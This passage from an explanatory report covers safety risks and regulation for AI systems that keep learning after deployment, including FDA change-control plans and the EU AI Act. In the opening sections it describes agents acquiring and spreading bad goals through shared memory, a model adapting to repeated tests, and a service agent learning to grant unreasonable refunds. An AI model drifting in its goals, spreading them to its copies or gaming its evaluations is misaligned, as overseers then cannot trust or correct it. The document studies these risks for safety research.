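Reflection is another possible cause. An agent with conflicting instructions may look for a more general principle that reconciles them. It may then come to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones, a process the researcher Richard Ngo calls *value systematisation*. Similarly, a person who moves from ordinary morality to utilitarianism may become more concerned about animals, but may also accept conclusions that almost everyone finds appalling. An agent that learns can keep such a conclusion after the conversation ends.

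One objection is that an agent can plan how to achieve a goal without asking whether the goal is worth achieving. The reply is that planning already involves questioning subgoals, and an agent that does this well may question its larger goals too. Researchers disagree about how likely that is, and there is little direct evidence.

Goals could also spread between copies of an agent through shared memory. If one copy writes a new priority in a common file, the others may adopt it. Alex Mallen argues that a desire for long-term influence is especially likely to spread, because it gives an agent a reason to influence later copies. Chatbots have already spread personas indirectly, by persuading users to post prompts online that bring out the same persona in other conversations. These processes could reinforce each other, for instance if an agent picks up a bad goal while working, turns it into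 a general principle and passes it on.

The danger depends on what kind of updates the agent makes. Updates are *bounded* if they can't take the agent arbitrarily far from the version that testers examined, and *readable* if they leave a record that people can understand, such as a text file. If updates are both bounded and readable, developers can look for signs of a new goal and delete the memories responsible. If they are unbounded and opaque, which is more likely when learning changes the weights, developers can return to an old checkpoint but may not know what went wrong or when. Even readable memories can have effects that nobody would predict from reading them, as in the case of the coding agent's strategy notes.

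Companies may therefore keep agents with opaque, unbounded updates for internal use and release only tested snapshots. But if such agents prove much more capable, competition could push companies to release them. *angles of attack for continual learning safety* recommends better *character training*, which would make a model's intended character hard to override even by training its weights directly. A company could also repeat a little of this training before each release.

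### Keeping updates small

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring a deployed model to stay within some measurable distance of its tested version, with an automatic retest if it moves too far. The choice of measure matters. Bach and colleagues compared other methods with a penalty on KL divergence, a standard measure of how much a model's answer probabilities have changed. The table shows the average share of harmful requests that succeeded during the four training tasks.

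| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Penalty on changed answers | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Random selection of examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Selection by gradient size | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

The penalty on changed answers made almost no difference, probably because the training data contained few harmful requests and the penalty therefore hardly covered the answers to them. Safety can also shift abruptly as the weights change. Bach and colleagues describe a *safety basin*, a region of possible weights outside which a model's safeguards collapse. The basin has sharp edges, so a small step near an edge can do more damage than a large one in the middle.

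The most effective method was to select which examples to train on. For each batch, the method discards examples with unusually high or low errors and calculates how strongly each remaining example would change the weights. It then keeps the 20% of the batch whose effect is closest to the median. Many of the excluded examples require very short answers, which clash with the model's usual wordy style. Results varied widely between training stages, and the method needs 51% more computation. It also left Qwen2.5 about five times as likely to comply with a harmful request as it had been before training. Bach and colleagues did not test the method with reinforcement learning.

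Mathematical bounds could give firmer assurance. For cases where safety and success aren't independent, Cho and colleagues prove that

change in safety ≤ √χ²

where χ² (chi-squared) is the average squared relative change in the probabilities of the different types of answer. If training typically changes each probability by a tenth, χ² is 0.01, and the share of safe answers could fall by up to ten percentage points. To limit the fall to 0.1 points, training could typically change each probability by only a thousandth. The bound is valid under their assumptions, but it leaves little room for learning.

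*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) limits the weights instead. Its software gives each weight an interval and proves that every combination of weights within those intervals meets a safety requirement. Suppose a simple filter blocks a message when 2w₁ + w₂ is above 1.5. If w₁ can vary between 0.9 and 1.1, and w₂ between −0.1 and 0.1, the total is always between 1.7 and 2.3, so the filter will block this message. The software repeats this calculation for many examples and makes the intervals as wide as the requirement allows. If later training pushes a weight outside its interval, the software moves it back to the nearest permitted value.

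This guarantee holds whatever data the update used, even if an attacker chose them. It also doesn't weaken with each update, because every version has to stay within the same intervals. Earlier test results would therefore carry over to later versions, at least for the situations the tests cover.

However, the method works best on small networks. The calculated range of outputs becomes too wide as a network gets deeper, so the early layers may be almost unable to change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on small image classifiers and on the final layer of larger systems, including hate speech filters attached to frozen language models. They did not certify that a whole language model would keep refusing dangerous requests.

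The guarantee also depends on the number of examples. With 3,000 examples and 95% confidence, their general formula requires a safety margin of √(ln 20 / 6,000), or 2.2 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points takes about 1.5 million examples. The earlier calculation needed only 3,000 because it covered only the case of no failures, while this formula allows for any number.

### Testing where a learner could go

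Without a proof, developers have to keep testing. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) warns that infrequent tests can miss harmful changes, and recommends continual evaluation for safety-critical uses. Chan points out that a model can adapt to repeated tests, especially if the results feed back into its learning. Testing a frozen copy and then discarding it prevents the model from learning directly from the questions. But if developers release only the updates that pass, they may still select models that are good at the test.

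Evaluators also cannot test every version of an assistant that learns separately from each of a million users. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose studying the different ways a learning system can change over time. Before release, evaluators would run many copies through long series of interactions with simulated users, attackers or tasks that the system chooses for itself. At regular intervals, they would pause each copy's learning and test its abilities and behaviour. They would then use the records from these runs to train a monitor that predicts how a deployed copy will change, so that it could flag dangerous changes early.

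These tests need realistic histories. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* suggests varying the order of a user's disclosures, the pauses between sessions and the memory settings. Simulated users can show how the system responds, but their simulated distress or dependence is not evidence about what happens to real people. It is also hard to invent months of connected memories for an agent that has not yet worked that long.

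Tests on a simulated copy may not predict how the deployed system will behave if small differences between the two grow quickly. A difference of 0.001 that doubles with each update reaches about 1 after ten updates. Measuring the starting point ten times more accurately would delay this by only three or four updates. A single event can have a large effect, as when the service agent changed its behaviour after one refund. Evaluators can also miss stable patterns of behaviour that a system reaches only from unusual starting points, and even many good runs cannot prove that no such pattern exists.

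Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that these obstacles could make their approach fail, and want developers to design systems that are easier to predict. Under a *contractive* learning rule, for example, differences between copies shrink with each update. Developers could also limit how much experience an agent accumulates, or stop its learning automatically when the monitor becomes uncertain. No one knows yet how much these limits would reduce an agent's usefulness.

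Some checks can run while the system is in use. Chan suggests classifiers that screen requests and answers, including some that read a model's internal activity and take little compute. She also suggests *metamorphic tests*, which check that a behaviour stays consistent when an irrelevant detail changes. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. Chan expects that such checks will not be enough on their own. Classifiers can also go out of date, because developers tune them to the version of the model they have before release.

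The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes to monitor the mechanisms behind safe behaviour. If researchers knew that 50 internal features produced a model's refusals, they could check those features after every update without trying thousands of prompts. They might even see damage before the model's answers changed. But researchers lack mature methods for following such features through training. Even if all 50 remained intact, the model could learn to comply with harmful requests in a way that bypassed them, so researchers would still need behavioural tests.

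### Why a frozen policy can also become unsafe

Behdin and colleagues argue that freezing a policy does not make it safe. They accept that testers can examine a fixed policy at length and catalogue its failures, but the results apply only to the conditions at the time of testing. Suppose a delivery robot falls on 0.01% of dry trips and 5% of icy ones. If 1% of trips are icy, it falls on about 0.06% of all trips. In a winter when 20% are icy, it falls on about 1%, or 17 times as often, so its safety report is out of date even though its weights have not changed.

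On this view, letting a frozen policy get worse and relying on people to retrain it both carry safety risks. An adaptive robot could start learning to walk on ice during the first cold week. Behdin and colleagues add that safety requirements change as researchers discover new dangers and governments pass new laws. They suggest that a continual learner may be able to adapt to new requirements without training from scratch. Developers could also correct a bad response soon after seeing it.

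They aim "to make adaptation safer than stagnation". They recommend monitoring the learner's performance and safety throughout deployment, keeping a fallback policy ready and exposing the system to deliberate changes during development.

This is a strong argument against freezing a system and never updating it, but a weaker one against freezing each version, testing it and replacing it often, which also lets developers respond to ice and new laws. The remaining advantage of continual learning is speed, which matters most where conditions change faster than people can retrain and test.

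A learner also adapts to a new safety requirement only if the requirement affects its reward or its instructions. Feedback about safety is often rare. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests a day, gives a dangerous answer to one in 10,000, and users report a tenth of those answers. It will receive one report every 100 days on average, along with constant feedback about ordinary work. Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to systems with a trustworthy reward. A robot that detects its own falls may have such a reward for avoiding them, but user satisfaction doesn't give a chatbot one for avoiding dangerous advice.

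### An experiment that could decide

Each existing experiment covers half of the dispute. Shao and colleagues measured how learning affected safety, but they did not compare the learners with frozen agents in a world that was becoming more dangerous for them. In Behdin and colleagues' rusting pendulum experiment, a frozen policy fell behind a learning one, but the learner had no safety training to lose and its reward was always accurate.

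A better experiment would start three copies of one system in the same changing environment. One would stay frozen, another would receive a tested update every month, and the third would learn continuously. Outsiders would choose the changes to the environment so that the developers couldn't prepare for them. They would also introduce a new safety rule halfway through. The experimenters would count serious failures from all causes, including outdated knowledge and weakened safeguards, and record how long each copy took to follow the new rule. They would also need hidden tests that never entered the learner's feedback.

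If the frozen copy had more serious failures than the continuous learner, Behdin and colleagues would be right about that kind of system. If the copy with monthly updates did best, the case for learning without pausing for tests would be weak. The results could well differ between a robot that learns to walk on ice and a language model that learns from its users' approval.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Reliably distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% takes about 23,500 tests of each copy every time the experimenters compare them. Detecting sudden changes like the service agent's also requires many repeated runs. If one learner in 20 eventually collapses, there is a 60% chance that none will collapse in an experiment with ten learners, and experimenters would need 59 learners for a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse.

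## Rules for products that go on learning: medical devices, aircraft and the EU AI Act

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, built its system around products that stay the same. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and generally requires a further application if the maker changes it later. That works for a hip implant, but a company that retrained its software every month might have to apply every month.

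In 2022, Congress created an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*, in which the maker describes future changes when it applies to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again.

### The three parts of a plan

The FDA set out what it expects in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current version, from August 2025, keeps the same three parts.

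In the *description of modifications*, the maker lists a few specific changes that it can test. It also states how often the device will change, whether people or software will make the changes, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

The *modification protocol* covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The maker has to fix the pass marks in advance and keep the test data out of training. If a new version fails because of the planned change itself, the maker has to record the failure and leave the old version in use.

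In the *impact assessment*, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together, because one change may affect another. For example, retraining software on images from one scanner may affect how well it works with a new one.

The FDA suggests three kinds of change that may be suitable for a plan. A maker can retrain a model on more data of the same type, accept data from new equipment, or adapt the device to a particular group of the patients it already serves. The device's intended use must stay the same.

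Makers may also propose updates that software carries out automatically, even continuously. The FDA considers these more complex and suggests that makers set clear limits on how far they can go. The certified weight intervals that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues developed could provide such limits. Their method can also use sample data from a planned change, such as support for more diseases, to allow the most change where later updates will need it.

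The FDA's recommendations aren't binding, and a maker can propose another approach. But if the maker departs from a plan the agency has authorised, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the agency can take action such as seizing it.

### An alarm for intensive care

The FDA illustrates the system with hypothetical devices, including one that monitors patients in intensive care. Its AI model reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms without making it much worse at detecting real emergencies.

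The FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original device catches 90% of emergencies, and the plan allows later versions to be at most two percentage points worse. After retraining, the maker has to show that false alarms have fallen significantly and that the device still catches at least 88% of emergencies. If the new version also catches 90% in the test, the maker needs about 610 emergencies to show this with 95% confidence, because the margin of error is then

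1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 610) ≈ 0.02

If the maker's hospitals record ten emergencies a day and the maker uses new ones for each test, it can update the device about once every two months.

The two-point margin applies to the original device. The FDA wants makers to compare each new version with both the original and the version before it, which would reveal small losses that add up over many updates.

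If the new version passes, the maker doesn't need to apply again. It updates the device's labelling, tells users and keeps a record of the change.

In another version of the story, the retrained model can also predict that a patient will become unstable, which nobody had planned. This could be worth more to a hospital than fewer false alarms, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the maker has to submit a new application before it can offer the device for that purpose.

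A plan can cover some things the maker can't name in advance. The maker of a hypothetical program for examining skin lesions doesn't know which smartphones will come out next year, but its plan can set a minimum camera quality. The maker can then add any phone that meets that minimum and performs as well in tests. It can't add a heat-sensing camera or offer the program directly to patients, because the plan covers neither.

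Even a planned change needs a new application if the maker can't carry it out as planned. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings for patients with a particular condition. The plan includes this change, but the company has to judge the model against a different reference standard (the answers accepted as correct), so the original authorisation doesn't cover the update.

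Plans suit cases where the maker knows what should improve and how to measure it, and lacks only the data. Learning by trial and reward would be harder to fit into a plan. A ventilator program that explored would sometimes recommend settings it rated as worse, and its maker would have to justify in advance the risk that this posed to patients.

### Few devices have plans

In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found that only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices authorised by the FDA from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan. They called this a possible missed opportunity to improve devices, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). Makers with different amounts of experience had obtained plans, so inexperience alone doesn't seem to explain the low number.

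Use of predetermined change control plans is growing in radiology, the field with the most AI devices. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counts 34 devices with plans among 870 radiology AI devices in the period up to April 2026. The FDA cleared 22 of the 34 in 2025. Across all fields, 170 devices had plans, but that total includes devices without AI.

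The public summaries of the radiology plans described no continuous monitoring and gave no level of drift that would trigger retraining. The full applications may include both, since makers can keep trade secrets out of the summaries. But a hospital that reads only the summary can't tell how much worse a device would have to get before its maker acted.

### Learned and learning AI in aircraft

Aviation regulators have been more cautious. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes *learned* AI, which finishes training before it enters service, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing in service. Engineers can assess learned AI as a fixed design and treat each retrained version as a new one. Learning AI would need safety assurance throughout its use, and the roadmap doesn't establish a method for this.

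The European Union Aviation Safety Agency took a similar position in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, also from 2024. Its guidance covers models that developers train in advance and freeze before approval. It excludes learning in service and defers reinforcement learning to later guidance. An airline can still benefit from new data, but the developer has to retrain the model on the ground and get the new version approved.

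One reason for the caution is that testing alone can't show that an aircraft is safe enough. On a large airliner, a failure that could cause a catastrophe should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take about three billion flight hours without a failure, by the same calculation that required 3,000 clean tests for a failure rate of 0.1%. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day would need about 820 years. Regulators therefore also rely on evidence about how engineers designed and built the system. Much of that evidence applies to one version of the software and may no longer hold once the software has retrained itself.

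### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers many industries. Its main requirements apply to *high-risk* systems, which include AI for certain sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing whether someone can repay a loan, and AI that affects safety in regulated products such as medical devices. A general coding assistant like Cursor isn't in either group.

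The Act explicitly allows high-risk systems to keep learning after release. Article 15 requires their developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, and to deal with any such *feedback loops* that remain.

Suppose a bank's system accepts applicants it estimates are at least 80% likely to repay. For people from one district, it estimates 70%, when in fact 90% would repay. Because it rejects them all, it gets no data on whether they would repay, so further learning can't correct the mistake. One remedy is exploration, which here means approving some of these applicants at random. If the bank approved 5% of 1,000 such applicants, it would lend to 50, about 45 would repay, and the system could correct its estimate.

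Detecting this kind of bias can require sensitive information, such as applicants' ethnicity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, lets developers use such data to find and correct bias only if other data are not enough. They must protect the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias.

Article 43 requires the developer of a high-risk system to complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, before selling it. A *substantial modification* requires a new assessment. A modification is substantial if the developer did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn, changes that the developer determined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial.

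This resembles the FDA's plan, but the Act gives developers much less guidance on how to describe a change. The bank's supplier could write that the system will update its estimates every month and keep its error rate below 5% in every district. It could also try writing only that the system will learn from repayments, which would cover almost anything. But developers must also document how they will keep the system compliant, which should rule out the vaguest descriptions. Technical standards may settle how precise the descriptions must be, but those standards are late.

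The delay is one reason the European Union postponed the requirements for high-risk systems in July 2026. The requirements will now apply to uses such as hiring and lending from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The postponement covers Article 15 but not the part of the Act that contains Article 43, though in practice a conformity assessment has little to check until the requirements apply. The amendments did not change the rules on feedback loops or on changes determined in advance.

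Aircraft and machinery follow a different route. The European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, and the existing aviation authorities remain in charge. The 2026 amendments moved machinery, including many industrial robots, to a similar arrangement. The Commission must add comparable AI requirements to the machinery rules, and these should apply by 2 August 2028.

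### When a system changes in a way nobody described

In all three cases, the maker has to show that an unexpected change is acceptable, though not always to an outsider. A medical device maker in the United States has to satisfy the FDA before it introduces a significant change that its plan doesn't cover. An aircraft manufacturer likewise needs approval for a changed design.

Under the AI Act, the developer first judges whether the change is substantial. If it is, the developer of a lending system also carries out the new assessment, and the authorities can check its work later. Of the sensitive uses the Act lists, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessor. Many medical devices need one under the EU's separate medical device rules.

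These procedures work best when people make the changes, because a company that decides to retrain a model knows there is a change to assess. A system that updates itself may have changed before anyone can apply for permission. The service agent, for example, learned to grant unreasonable refunds between two rounds of tests. If a medical device changed similarly, patients would be exposed to the new behaviour until somebody noticed.

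The FDA therefore asks makers how they will monitor a device after each update, how they will detect worse results in particular groups of patients, and whether they can return to an earlier version. Limits on automatic updates also help, but only if they cover the right measures of performance. The intensive-care alarm could become slower to sound while staying within its limits for false alarms and missed emergencies, if nobody measured the delay.

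### Whether the rules hold back safer updates

Some makers argue that such rules keep patients from getting better software. In October 2025, the Australian company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt several types of radiology AI from review before sale. It called the existing rules "burdensome and ill-suited to the rapidly evolving nature of AI", according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* explains that the exemption would have let companies with clearance for such software add new capabilities without another application if they studied the results after release.

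The FDA refused the exemption in April 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists the agency's concerns as variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after release. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) had objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products. The refusal therefore doesn't settle whether the FDA should review every improvement to an existing device.

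New products are still reaching hospitals despite the review process. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. But that figure doesn't show how often makers delayed or abandoned improvements to older devices.

The case for reviewing updates before release depends heavily on how quickly monitoring would catch a bad one, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose ten makers each have an update ready for a program that reads 10,000 scans a month. Nine of the updates would each prevent five missed tumours a month, and the tenth would cause 50 more. If review takes six months and catches the bad update, 270 tumours are missed that the other nine would have caught. Without review, the bad update causes 300 missed tumours if monitoring takes six months to catch it, but only 50 if monitoring takes one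 month. Review therefore leads to slightly fewer missed tumours than immediate release when monitoring is slow, but many more when it is fast.

The makers' objection is stronger against one of the EU's transitional rules. To give developers time, the EU lets high-risk systems already on the market when the new requirements start to apply stay on sale without meeting them. If a system's design changes significantly, all the requirements apply at once. A developer could therefore save money by leaving an old system alone, even if an update would make it safer. It is also unclear whether a system that retrains itself would keep the exemption.

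Rules that apply only when a product changes also don't require a new application when a frozen model becomes less accurate because the patients it is used on have changed. Makers must report harm to patients, but a gradual rise in missed diagnoses may not look like a series of incidents. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has ordered the FDA to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee how AI devices perform after release.
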